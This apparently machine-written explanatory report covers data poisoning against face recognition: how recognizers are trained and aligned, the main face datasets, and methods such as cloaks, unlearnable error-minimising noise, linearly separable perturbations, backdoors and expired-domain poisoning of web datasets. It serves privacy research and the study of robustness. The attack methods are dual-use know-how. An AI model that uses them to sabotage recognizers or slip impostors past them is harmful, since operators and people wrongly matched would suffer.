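# Data poisoning and adversarial attacks on face recognition training data

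## How face recognizers are trained and where altered photos enter

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from images of their faces. A modern system uses a neural network to turn each face image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is nearly the same for different photos of one person and clearly different for photos of different people. A face recognizer consists of this network and a rule for comparing embeddings. Police forces, border agencies, shops and employers run such systems, and many of the photos they depend on come from the open web.

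Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data used to train a machine learning system so that the system behaves differently. In face recognition, some people alter their own photos before posting them, hoping that a company that scrapes the photos will later fail to recognize their faces. Others alter training data to sabotage somebody else's recognizer or to get an impostor past it.

Researchers use different names for the parties. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, follow the custom of poisoning research and call the photo owner the "attacker" and the company that scrapes the photos the "defender", though they note that the company is the one breaching privacy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, call the owner the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary".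 Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, say the field lacks a common definition and coin the terms "Trackee" and "Tracker".

This report distinguishes three parties. A protector is a person who alters their own photos before publishing them, or a tool that does this for them. A model trainer collects photos and uses them to train a recognizer or build a database of known faces. A malicious poisoner alters training data to make another party's recognizer fail or admit an impostor. Protectors and malicious poisoners both work against the model trainer, so a data-cleaning method that safeguards a recognizer from poisoners can also breach protectors' privacy.

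### From an upload to a trained network

Suppose Ruth posts a portrait on a public profile, and a model trainer's scraper copies it along with her name. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) divide what happens next into stages. First, software finds the face, shifts and scales it to a standard position (alignment), and crops away the rest. These steps are called the extraction pipeline, and every later stage uses only the crop. The crop can then help train the network or go into the gallery, the stored, named embeddings or photos that the system compares new photos against.

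Training usually takes the form of a classification exercise. The trainer adds a temporary final layer with one output for each person in the training set and adjusts the network until it picks the right person for each photo. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, made this exercise deliberately harder. Their embedding has 512 numbers and a length of one, so it is a point on a sphere. The final layer holds one direction on the same sphere for each person, which works as a centre for that person's photos. Write θⱼ for the angle between a photo's embedding and the centre of person j, and y for the person the photo really shows. Training pushes down the loss

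L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θᵧ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θᵧ + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

averaged over the photos, with a scale s of 64 and a margin m of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The margin makes each photo look 29 degrees further from its own centre than it is. A photo that lies 30 degrees away would score 64 × cos 30° ≈ 55 for the right person; with the margin it scores only about 33. The network can reduce the loss by drawing the photo closer to its centre or by moving it away from other people's, and over millions of photos this yields tight clusters with gaps between them. Losses of this kind go by the name of margin-based losses.

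The formula rewards any pattern in the pixels that predicts the name on the photo, whether or not the pattern is part of a face. Several kinds of poisoning depend on this.

Once training ends, Deng and colleagues discard the final layer and keep only the part that computes embeddings. They also remove from the training set anyone who appears in the test sets, because the network has to work on people outside the training set. A system can therefore recognise Ruth with a network that was never trained on photos of her, as long as the gallery contains at least one.

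### Matching a new photo against the gallery

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) distinguishes enrolment, in which the system stores an embedding (a list of numbers), from authentication, in which it compares a fresh embedding with the stored ones. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which multiplies two embeddings number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors, giving a result from −1 to 1. If the embeddings have length one, the division is unnecessary, and ranking by cosine similarity gives the same order as ranking by ordinary distance, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

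This example uses a gallery of three people, with invented embeddings of three numbers each. Ruth's entry is (0.8, 0.6, 0), Omar's is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and Lena's is (0.6, 0, −0.8). A camera takes a new photo of Ruth, and the network computes the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its score against Ruth's entry is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Its score is 0.48 against Omar's entry and 0.36 against Lena's. The table adds three more searches and compares a system that always returns the closest name with one that requires a score of at least 0.6.

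| Search | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Closest name | With threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photo of Ruth | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.36 | Ruth | Ruth |
| Stranger, embedding (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.36 | Omar | no match |
| New photo of Ruth; her gallery photo altered, so that her entry is (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.36 | Omar | no match |
| Altered new photo of Ruth, embedding (0, 0.28, 0.96); gallery untouched | 0.17 | 0.94 | −0.77 | Omar | Omar |

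Omar's own stored embedding scores 0.94 against the altered gallery entry, so a search for Omar could now also return Ruth's name. Wenger and colleagues list harm to other people in the database as a risk of tools that work by causing misidentification.

Grother's slides on the face recognition benchmarks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe the threshold as a policy set by the system's owner. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more misses. NIST counts a false match when photos of two different people score at or above the threshold. The false match rate, also known as the false-accept rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a false match. One NIST analysis used a threshold that had given a rate of 0.00003 on police mugshots, or three false matches in 100,000 comparisons.

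A false match rate of 0.00003 per comparison still produces many false matches when the gallery is large. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor reporting its own results, puts the gallery in NIST's largest identification test at 12 million people. At that rate, a single search of the gallery would return 360 wrong people on average. One-to-many searches are therefore measured by the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return somebody. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, by another vendor, Neurotechnology, describes tests that capped this rate at 0.3%. Meeting that cap with 12 million entries requires a false match rate of roughly 2.5 in ten billion per comparison.

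A strict threshold helps a protector, because Ruth's true score only has to fall below it, but it hinders an impostor, whose score has to rise above it. Some searches use no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) calls these investigations, and they return a fixed number of candidates for a person to review. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a list of 50 could be enough for the police, in which case Ruth stays hidden only if at least 50 other people in the gallery score higher than she does.

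Many poisoning experiments test closed-set classification, which is simpler than what deployed systems do. Every test photo shows someone from the training set, and the network's final layer picks one of the known names. Deployed systems do open-set matching, where most people in the gallery were absent from training and the person in front of the camera may be absent from the gallery too. Deng and colleagues point out that features good enough to separate a fixed list of people can still be too weak for open-set use. Some experiments use an intermediate task, a gallery search that always returns the closest name. Fan and colleagues define recognition this way, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use the same rule on FaceScrub, a dataset of 530 celebrities. An error rate from such a test cannot distinguish a harmless "no match" from a false accusation of Omar, and 530 people is far fewer than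 12 million.

### The training set and the gallery

Altered photos in the training set change the network and therefore every embedding it computes, including those of people who altered nothing. But one person's photos are usually a tiny share of the set. One of the sets that Deng and colleagues trained on holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, or about 68 each, so a person who altered all 68 of their photos would control about 0.001% of the data. Wenger and colleagues conclude that tools aimed at this stage need either control of much of the dataset or coordination among many users, and that a trainer who notices the damage can switch to other data. Many operators, including large companies and government agencies, also buy or license a finished network, so they don't use the photos they scrape for training.

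Altered photos that enter the gallery corrupt only the entry of the person they show and do not change the network. Ruth can do this alone with a few photos. The weakness is that one unaltered photo of her, stored beside the altered one, brings the score back to 0.96 in the worked example.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe poisoning a "training set," but their main experiments store the altered photos as a gallery for a fixed, pretrained network. They also test a mixed arrangement, in which the trainer adds a classification layer to such a network and adjusts it on the scraped photos. They consider this less typical of large systems, where nobody has a complete list of names in advance.

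Galleries can also grow as new photos are added. According to Wenger and colleagues, US border authorities add photos of foreign travellers taken at entry points to a larger database of reference images. Fan and colleagues built a similar tracker that starts with one photo of the target and adds each new one it recognises. Clip2Protect, a tool that disguises faces with generated make-up, hid fewer than 20% of the target's photos from this tracker. Each disguised photo that the tracker recognised gave it information about the disguise.

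A malicious poisoner has to get images into a dataset they don't own. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses with labels, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve new pictures under the old labels. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* for lists that included the face datasets PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face.

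### What the alteration is for

One aim of altering photos is to make them useless for training. An unlearnable example is a training image altered so that a model trained on it performs poorly on clean images. This often works because the alteration adds a shortcut, an easy pattern tied to the label that the network learns instead of the face. Success is measured by clean test accuracy, which is how accurate a model trained on altered photos is on unaltered ones. Low accuracy means strong protection.

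Another aim is to make a recognizer misidentify one person without affecting its recognition of anyone else. A cloak is a perturbation that does this by moving a photo's embedding away from the person's true one, as in the third row of the table. Fawkes and LowKey are the best-known cloaking programs.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the image, is present. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives two conditions for success. The model must be about as accurate on normal images as one trained without the backdoor, and images with the trigger must have a high probability (the attack success rate) of producing the attacker's chosen answer. The poisoning ratio is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the whole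 training set. These definitions cover classifiers with a fixed list of answers. An open-set recognizer has no such list, so the trigger must move an image's embedding close to that of someone in the gallery.

A model trainer who tests a recognizer on clean photos will soon find out if the training data was useless. The same test won't reveal a well-made backdoor, and a cloak affects too few people to noticeably change the recognizer's average accuracy.

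Evasion alters only the test photo submitted for matching and leaves both the network and the gallery intact. The fourth row of the table is an example, and adversarial make-up and patterned spectacles are physical versions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues observe that evasion favours the evader, since the operator has to commit to a system first and the evader can adapt to it. With poisoning, the protector commits first, because the perturbation is fixed once a scraper has copied the photo, and the model trainer can choose a method afterwards. Evidence from one setting does not carry over to the other, since a perturbation that defeats matching at test time may do nothing to a network that trains on it.

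### The limits a protector works under

Ruth can't mislabel her photos, because she posts them under her own name and the model trainer attaches the labels. Poisoning that changes only the images and leaves the labels correct is called clean-label poisoning. Guo and colleagues contrast it with corrupted-label attacks, in which the attacker also chooses the label. A malicious poisoner may be able to do that, but someone protecting their own photos almost never can.

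The photo must also still look like Ruth to her friends. Researchers usually enforce this with a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A common choice is 8/255, which means that on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with the value 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. The budget is only a rough measure of visibility, since a change of eight levels is easier to spot on a smooth cheek than in hair.

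The protector normally cannot inspect the target network, so the protector's software computes the perturbation on a known network, called a surrogate model, hoping that it will also work on the unknown one. To make a cloak, the software computes the photo's embedding on the surrogate, finds the small pixel changes that would move it furthest from the true embedding, applies them, trims anything over the perturbation budget, and repeats. Researchers call this the black-box setting. In the white-box setting, the protector has the target network's parameters. Zhang and colleagues note that the black-box setting is the harder test for protection, because a face cloak has to defeat the commercial service in actual use, not the surrogate.

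Much of the early work did not pass that test. Of the 30 tools that Wenger and colleagues counted in 2021, seven assumed white-box access and only 12 had been tested against at least one real-world system. Even black-box experiments can leave out part of the problem the protector faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that all the images in their experiments were already aligned and of one fixed size, so the experiments did not test whether the perturbations would survive an unknown extraction pipeline.

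## How face datasets differ from general image datasets

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard general image datasets, contain animals, vehicles and household objects photographed from different angles and at different sizes. A face training set contains only faces, and the extraction pipeline moves each one to nearly the same place in the image. Some of this uniformity comes from how builders choose the photos, but most comes from alignment.

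### Collecting and cleaning the photos

Builders of large face datasets usually start from a list of famous names, because a search for a celebrity returns many photos already labeled with a name. In *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) built CASIA-WebFace from the film database IMDb, where each celebrity has a main photo and a gallery of photos tagged with names. A gallery photo often shows several people, and the tags do not indicate which face belongs to which name. The team started with each person's main photo and added gallery photos that show a single face. An existing recognizer then assigned the remaining faces, choosing only among the names tagged on each photo. The team checked the groups by hand and removed people with fewer than 15 images. They also removed 1,043 people whose names appear in a common test set, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

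*VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) has about as many people but far more photos of each. The team began with 500,000 names and kept the 9,244 for which roughly 90% of the first 100 Google results showed one person. They downloaded 1,000 images for each name, then 200 more for the name plus "sideview" and 200 for the name plus "very young", to get profiles and childhood pictures. Face detection, outlier filtering, duplicate removal and human checks reduced the 12.9 million downloads to 3.3 million images.

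Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *MS-Celeb-1M*, collected about 100 search results for each of 100,000 celebrities. The "1M" refers to a list of a million names that a recognizer should eventually cover. They did no manual cleaning and argued that neural networks tolerate some wrong labels. Their own example of noise is a composite of Steve Jobs and the actor who played him. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *WebFace260M*, citing earlier work, put the dataset's noise rate at around 50%. Deng and colleagues trained on MS1MV2, their cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, which contains 85,000 people. They used annotators matched to the ethnicity of the people shown, since borderline cases are hard for someone who doesn't know the face.

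Zhu and colleagues could not check 260 million images by hand, so they put the photos for each name in a folder and assumed that one person dominates each folder. A network trained on MS1MV2 computed an embedding for every face, a clustering algorithm grouped the faces within each folder, and the team kept only the largest group. If the average embeddings of two folders had a cosine similarity above 0.7, the team merged the folders. If the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7, they deleted the smaller folder. They then trained a new network on the remaining photos and used it to clean the full collection again, for three rounds in all. In the first round, clustering alone cut 260.9 million faces to 61.8 million. The team estimated from its own sampling that the final subset, WebFace42M, has a noise rate below 10%, so as many as four million labels could still be wrong.

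| Dataset | People | Images | Images per person (mean) | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 494,414 | 47 | clustering, then manual check |
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 3.3 million | 363 | automatic and manual |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | none |
| MS1MV2 | 85,000 | 5.8 million | 68 | automatic and manual |
| WebFace260M | 4.0 million | 260.9 million | 65 | none |
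| WebFace42M | 2.1 million | 42.5 million | 21 | automatic |

The number of images per person varies widely around the mean. VGGFace2 has between 80 and 843 images per person, and WebFace42M has between 3 and more than 300. Cao and colleagues give a minimum of 2 for CASIA-WebFace, which conflicts with its builders' cut-off of 15. Companies have trained on larger private collections. Zhu and colleagues cite 200 million images of 8 million people at Google and 500 million images of 10 million people at Facebook.

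MS-Celeb-1M had no cleaning method, but those for the other datasets above all rely partly on an older recognizer. They are likely to remove a photo whose embedding lies far from those of the person's other photos, whether it shows someone else, shows the right person from an odd angle, or carries a protector's perturbation. The builders were trying to remove wrong labels, but the procedure can also defend against poisoning.

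Several of these sets are no longer available from their makers. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) says MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2 were withdrawn because the people shown had not consented. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists both sets and WebFace260M as unavailable from their original sources, and reports that leading computer vision conferences caution against using retracted data. Withdrawal has not ended their use. *Beyond Real Faces* lists MS1MV2 as available, although it consists of photos from MS-Celeb-1M. *How Private is Private?* (2026) still uses MS1MV2 and WebFace42M under research-only licences, and *SteerFace* (Mi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains on CASIA-WebFace.

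These collections are snapshots, so a portrait that Ruth alters and posts today cannot enter a copy of MS1MV2 that a trainer already has. It can only enter a newer collection or somebody's gallery. A dataset published as web addresses is less fixed, because its contents depend on what the servers return. *Face Clustering* (2017) reports that an attempt to download the 2.6 million images of VGGFace, the predecessor of VGGFace2, yielded 2.2 million. Some of those were placeholders that hosts serve for deleted photos.

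### Alignment step by step

Dataset builders and deployed systems align and crop faces in much the same way. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. A detector such as MTCNN or RetinaFace finds the face and predicts five landmarks: the two eye centres, the nose tip and the two mouth corners. Software then computes the rotation, scaling and shift that bring these points as close as possible to a fixed template, applies them to the photo, and cuts out a square. For ArcFace, the square is 112×112 pixels. If a photo contained several faces, Zhu and colleagues kept only the largest.

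The template consists of ten numbers. *face align*, a script hosted on Hugging Face, has them in this order, measured in pixels from the top left corner of the crop:

- eye on the viewer's left (38.2946, 51.6963)
- eye on the viewer's right (73.5318, 51.5014)
- nose tip (56.0252, 71.7366)
- left mouth corner (41.5493, 92.3655)
- right mouth corner (70.7299, 92.2041)

The eyes are therefore about 35.2 pixels apart and slightly above the middle of the square. If the eyes in a photo are 60 pixels apart, matching them to the template requires a scale of 35.2/60, or about 0.59.

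The actual computation uses all five points. Write pᵢ for the landmarks in the photo and qᵢ for those in the template. The software looks for a scale s, a rotation R and a shift t that minimise the sum of squared distances

E = Σᵢ ‖qᵢ − (s·R·pᵢ + t)‖²

The standard solution is Umeyama's method, which works in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions it reduces to a short formula. Subtract the average position from each set of landmarks, and call the results (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the photo and (uᵢ, vᵢ) for the template. Then

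a = Σ(xᵢuᵢ + yᵢvᵢ) / Σ(xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

b = Σ(xᵢvᵢ − yᵢuᵢ) / Σ(xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

The scale is √(a² + b²), the tangent of the rotation angle is b/a, and the shift places the mean position of the photo landmarks on that of the template landmarks. This is called a similarity transform because it changes the face's size, angle and position but not its proportions. With only four adjustable values, it can rarely match all ten coordinates.

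The table shows the formula applied to two invented sets of landmarks, one for a person facing the camera with eyes 60 pixels apart and the other for a person whose head is turned to one side.

| Landmark | Template | Facing camera: photo | Facing camera: crop | Turned head: photo | Turned head: crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | (38.3, 51.7) | (270, 300) | (38.4, 51.6) | (280, 300) | (45.3, 50.2) |
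| Right eye | (73.5, 51.5) | (330, 300) | (73.4, 51.4) | (320, 300) | (70.6, 49.1) |
| Nose tip | (56.0, 71.7) | (300, 335) | (56.0, 71.9) | (285, 335) | (49.5, 72.2) |
| Left mouth corner | (41.5, 92.4) | (275, 370) | (41.6, 92.4) | (280, 370) | (47.3, 94.4) |
| Right mouth corner | (70.7, 92.2) | (325, 370) | (70.7, 92.2) | (312, 370) | (67.5, 93.5) |

For the front-facing person, b is almost zero, so the scale is approximately a = 4,634.6/7,950 ≈ 0.583, slightly less than the eyes alone would give. Every landmark ends up within a fifth of a pixel of its template position. The turned head gets a scale of 0.632, but its left eye ends up 7 pixels from the template position and its nose 6.6 pixels away, because rotating and scaling a flat image can't turn a head back towards the camera.

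The software fills the crop by running the transform backwards. It finds where each of the 12,544 crop pixels falls in the photo and blends the photo pixels nearest that point. At a scale of 0.583, neighbouring crop pixels lie 1.7 photo pixels apart, and the crop covers a region of the photo 192 pixels wide.

Not every recognizer uses exactly this crop. For 128-pixel crops, *face align* keeps the face the same size as in a 112-pixel crop, adds 8 pixels on each side and puts all the extra height at the bottom. Another template places the eyes about 30 pixels apart in a 112-pixel frame, which makes the face 15% smaller. Yi and colleagues used grey 100×100 images aligned by only two landmarks. Cao and colleagues enlarged the detected box to include the whole head and took random 224×224 crops from it during training, without aligning the faces to a template. The model trainer therefore chooses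 whether the faces share a layout, and this choice can differ between systems trained on the same photos.

### Comparison with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

General object photos cannot be aligned in this way. *AFFACT* (Günther, Rozsa and Boult, 2016) notes that, unlike faces, they have no natural alignment. A chair and a fish have no landmarks in common. Even within one ImageNet class, such as a dog breed, the head may be anywhere in the picture or outside it.

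The background also matters less in a face crop. An ImageNet photo of a boat usually includes water, which a network can use to recognise the boat. The ArcFace crop is about 3.2 times as wide as the distance between the pupils, or roughly 20 centimetres for an adult whose pupils are 6.3 centimetres apart. Most of it is face, with some hair and a little background near the edges.

Face datasets usually treat each person as a class, so they have many more classes than general image datasets and fewer images in each. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 6,000 images, and the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,280 training images each. By comparison, MS1MV2 has about 85,000 classes averaging 68 images, and WebFace42M has two million averaging 21. Someone who alters every photo of themselves therefore controls a whole class, even though their photos are a tiny share of the dataset.

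Classes in a face dataset are easier to define than classes of objects, but harder to tell apart. Two people are always distinct, while the boundary between two kinds of object can be subjective. However, a CIFAR-10 network can distinguish a frog from a lorry by colour and outline, whereas every class in a face dataset has the same outline. Guo, Zhang and colleagues add that the differences between classes shrink as the number of people grows, because the dataset starts to include lookalikes and twins. Differences within a class remain large, since photos of one celebrity can span decades and show different make-up and hairstyles.

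Deng and colleagues measured how well a trained network separates different people's faces in embedding space. After ArcFace training on CASIA-WebFace, a photo's embedding lay on average 38° from the centre of that person's embeddings, and the nearest other person's centre was 66° away. Without ArcFace's margin, the averages were 51° and 59°. That narrow gap suggests that different people's faces are not easy to separate, although the angles do not show how different the original pixels were.

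### Measuring regularity

Averaging many images pixel by pixel shows the effect of alignment. Suppose an eye has a brightness of 60 and skin has 180. If the eye covers a certain pixel in every photo, the average there is 60 and the variance is zero. If faces appear anywhere in the frame and an eye covers that pixel in only 5% of photos, the average is 174, and neighbouring pixels have nearly the same average. Real faces vary more than this, but an average of aligned faces is still recognisable as a blurred face, with dark areas for the eyes and mouth. An average of images as varied as ImageNet's is close to a uniform grey-brown. The variance at each pixel measures the same difference, as long as the crops also have similar lighting and contrast.

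An average face drawn from a 3D face model is not evidence that the pixels of the original photos line up, because such a model draws a face whatever values it receives. To compare real datasets with synthetic ones, Mi and colleagues fitted a 3D face model to every photo, averaged the values for shape, expression, texture and lighting, and drew the resulting face. They found differences in colour tone.

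Landmarks learned without labels give better evidence that positions correspond to parts. Thewlis, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017), in *Unsupervised learning of object landmarks by factorized spatial embeddings*, trained a network to mark points on an image so that the points moved correctly when the researchers distorted the image. The training did not require a point to fall on the same part of different people's faces, but it usually did, and the learned points accurately predicted hand-marked facial landmarks. The method also found consistent points on shoes and animals, though the researchers judged those results only by eye. Corresponding parts are thus common within a category of object, and a face dataset is unusual in that all of its classes belong to one category.

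An experiment by Günther and colleagues shows how much a network can come to depend on this layout. They trained networks on aligned photos from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity images, to recognise 40 attributes such as hair colour. They then enlarged each test image, took crops from the centre and the corners, and averaged the predictions, as is common in general image classification. This raised the error rate from about 8% to more than 10%. The corner crops moved the face by up to 16 pixels in each direction and also made it 14% larger, so the result mixes the effects of position and size. The networks recognised attributes, not identities, so the size of the effect may differ for a face recogniser.

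A network can be trained not to depend on face alignment. When Günther and colleagues randomly shifted, rotated, rescaled and blurred the training images, the network needed only a detected face box at test time and reached accuracy similar to that on aligned faces. A model trainer who does the same deliberately makes the training images less regular, which may matter to a protector who relies on that regularity.

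### Where faces stop lining up

Alignment leaves a lot of variation for the network to handle, and pose causes the largest departures from the template. Deng and colleagues tested how well one model could tell whether two photos showed the same person. It was right on 99.8% of pairs in LFW, 95.5% in a version chosen for large age gaps and 92.1% in a version chosen for differences in pose.

Facial expressions move the landmarks. If the front-facing person in the worked example smiles and their mouth widens from 50 to 64 pixels, the scale falls from 0.583 to 0.553, and the eyes end up 33.2 pixels apart in the crop instead of 35.0. A smile can therefore change where features appear in the crop even if they did not move on the face. Masks, hats and glasses hide parts of the face, so the detector must estimate the position of a covered mouth corner, for example. Zhu and colleagues labelled all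 three in WebFace42M.

Detectors also differ in where they locate a face and whether they find one at all. *Face Clustering* ran the detector from the Dlib software library on CASIA-WebFace and obtained faces for only 404,992 of the 494,414 images, a loss of 18%. In a test on CelebA by Günther and colleagues, a detector missed only 40 of 19,962 faces, but in about 22% of cases its box overlapped by less than half with the box computed from hand-marked landmarks. Much of that gap may come from different conventions about how much of the head to include. Landmark alignment removes such differences if the landmarks are accurate. Yi and colleagues describe CASIA-WebFace as aligned but left its misaligned faces uncorrected.

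FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, two high-resolution portrait sets that researchers often use to test privacy tools, have a regular layout, but they show more hair and background than the recognizer's ArcFace crop. In FFHQ the eyes are about 24.6% of the image width apart, against 31.5% in the ArcFace template, so the face is about 1.28 times as large in the aligned crop as in the whole photo shrunk to the same size. Parlayıcı and colleagues report the same ratio for FFHQ, 1.31 for CelebA-HQ and 1.10 for the make-up dataset LADN. A recognizer given whole FFHQ portraits therefore receives faces at a size that was rare in its training data.

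### Expectations for poisoning

If a pixel position usually falls on the same part of the face, one perturbation should work on many people. A pattern that disturbs the features a network computes around Ruth's eyes would also fall on Omar's eyes, and a generator trained on faces would have to handle less variety than one trained on ImageNet. Researchers can test this by computing a pattern on some people and measuring how much of its effect remains on others, with and without alignment. There is less reason to expect this of cloaks, because moving Omar's embedding in the direction that hides Ruth may do little to hide him.

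Both protectors and model trainers can also model the alignment step. The template and fitting method are public, so a protector's software can reproduce the crop and compute the perturbation for the pixels that the network will receive. A model trainer has the same information and can easily switch to another detector, template or crop size. Computing perturbations with one extraction pipeline and measuring their effect with another tests whether they survive such a switch.

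Photos of one person form a cluster in embedding space, which let Zhu and colleagues discard most of a web crawl automatically. An altered photo may also fall outside the cluster, and outliers should be easier to spot when clean images resemble one another. But a change of 8/255 per pixel is small compared with the difference between a frontal portrait and a profile in sunglasses, so a filter strict enough to catch the altered photo may also discard the profile. A fair test would report how many altered photos a filter catches for a given loss of genuine ones, and compare that with the same filter's result on CIFAR-10.

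## Noise that makes face photos useless for training

To make a photo useless for training, a protector has to influence a network that nobody has trained yet. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed doing this with noise that makes the training task too easy. They assume that protectors can alter only their own photos, only once and before uploading them, and cannot control the training.

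### The min-min objective

Write xᵢ for a photo, yᵢ for the name attached to it, δᵢ for the noise added to it, and L for the classification loss of a network f with weights θ. The trainer chooses the weights that minimise the total loss on the altered photos. The protector wants those weights to give a high loss on clean photos. Solving this directly would mean training a full network for every candidate set of noise, testing it on clean photos and adjusting the noise, which is impractical for deep networks. Huang and colleagues replaced the problem with an easier one:

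min_θ Σᵢ min_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ )

The inner minimisation finds the noise, within the perturbation budget ε, that lowers the loss most. The outer minimisation trains a surrogate model on the noisy photos, as the trainer would. Clean photos no longer appear in the formula. The method assumes that a network with a low loss on noisy photos has learned little from the faces.

The protector's software starts with a surrogate model that has random weights, then alternates between the two minimisations. The settings here are for separate noise on each CIFAR-10 image.

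1. Train the surrogate for ten steps on the photos with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and update each photo 20 times. Each update moves every pixel value by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the loss, then trims any total change larger than ε.
3. Measure the surrogate's error on the noisy photos. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to step 1.

A low loss stops learning because it comes with a small gradient, which determines how far each training step changes the weights. If the network gives the right name a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to the right name's score is p − 1. The training step pushes that score up with a strength of 0.5 when p = 0.5, but only 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the photo has one-fiftieth of the influence.

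The trainer's network also starts with random weights, so its loss is high at first and it has to learn something to lower it. If the noise predicts the names more simply than the faces do, the network learns the noise first. The loss then falls and the gradient shrinks before the faces have had much effect. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this account. The weights of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 changed far less when the images carried error-minimising noise than when they were clean.

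The account may be too simple for the start of training. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) found that networks learn from both the images and the noise early on, and that the noise then takes over through the network's first layers. It proposes a staged training procedure to prevent this, and reports that the procedure defeated every leading method of the time.

### Noise that raises the loss

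Reversing the sign in step 2 produces error-maximising noise, the usual kind of adversarial perturbation, which makes a photo hard for an already trained network to classify. Huang and colleagues found that such noise, computed separately for each image in 20 steps, did not stop a new network from learning. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, perhaps partly because they used 250 steps per image. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared the methods at their best settings on CIFAR-10 in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, clean test accuracy was 6.25% with Fowl and colleagues' noise and 19.93% with error-minimising noise.

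An accuracy of 6.25% is below the 10% that random guessing would give, so the network had learned something systematically wrong. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each image with the class its noise pushed it towards, a network trained on those images worked on clean ones. The noise therefore contains usable features of the other class. With faces, it would be as if photos of Ruth, labelled with her name, contained traces of Omar's features, and the network learned to identify Omar as Ruth.

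Noise that lowers the loss and noise that raises it can thus both ruin a training set. Yu and colleagues looked for a property that the two kinds share.

### A shortcut that a linear rule can read

Yu and colleagues took the noise from four methods, without the images, and labelled each piece with the class of the image it came from. A linear classifier, which only multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, fitted the labels with 91.5% to 100% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 49.9% on the clean CIFAR-10 images. Noise that a linear rule can sort by class is called linearly separable.

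A short calculation shows how noise too faint to see can be so easy to read. A 112×112 colour crop has 37,632 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Ruth's software draws a random plus or minus for each value, once, and then shifts the values in all her photos by 8/255 in those directions. The Euclidean length of this pattern is

√37,632 × 8/255 ≈ 194 × 0.0314 ≈ 6.1

To detect the pattern, a linear rule multiplies each value in the crop by the matching sign, adds the products and divides by 194. The pattern always contributes 6.1 to the result. The face contributes a positive or negative amount, because the signs are unrelated to the face. If pixel values typically differ from the average by 0.25, the size of that amount is also typically about 0.25. Ruth's pattern therefore contributes about 24 times as much as the face.

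With 10,575 people, each with their own random pattern, the highest score for a wrong name would usually be about 1, so the rule would still pick Ruth. On CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values, the same budget gives a length of 1.7, which is seven times the interference. The calculation assumes that the pattern reaches the crop unchanged, but the software that aligns Ruth's photo rotates and shrinks the pattern too.

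### Linearly separable perturbations

If linear separability is enough, a protector does not need a surrogate model. Yu and colleagues tested this with synthetic noise that later papers call linearly separable perturbations (LSP). Their program assigns each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and scatters random points around it, one for each image in the class. It turns each coordinate of a point into an 8×8 square of pixels, joins the squares into an image, scales it down and adds it to a photo. A 112×112 crop would need a grid of 15×15 squares, so the cube would have 225 dimensions and far more corners than there are people.

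This noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.69% to 13.54%. Generating it took less than three seconds, even for 100 classes of ImageNet, compared with more than 28,000 seconds for error-minimising noise. The squares were necessary. When the team drew a separate random value for every pixel, a network trained with ordinary random crops and flips remained accurate on clean images. Crops and flips move the pattern, and giving neighbouring pixels the same value makes it less sensitive to such shifts.

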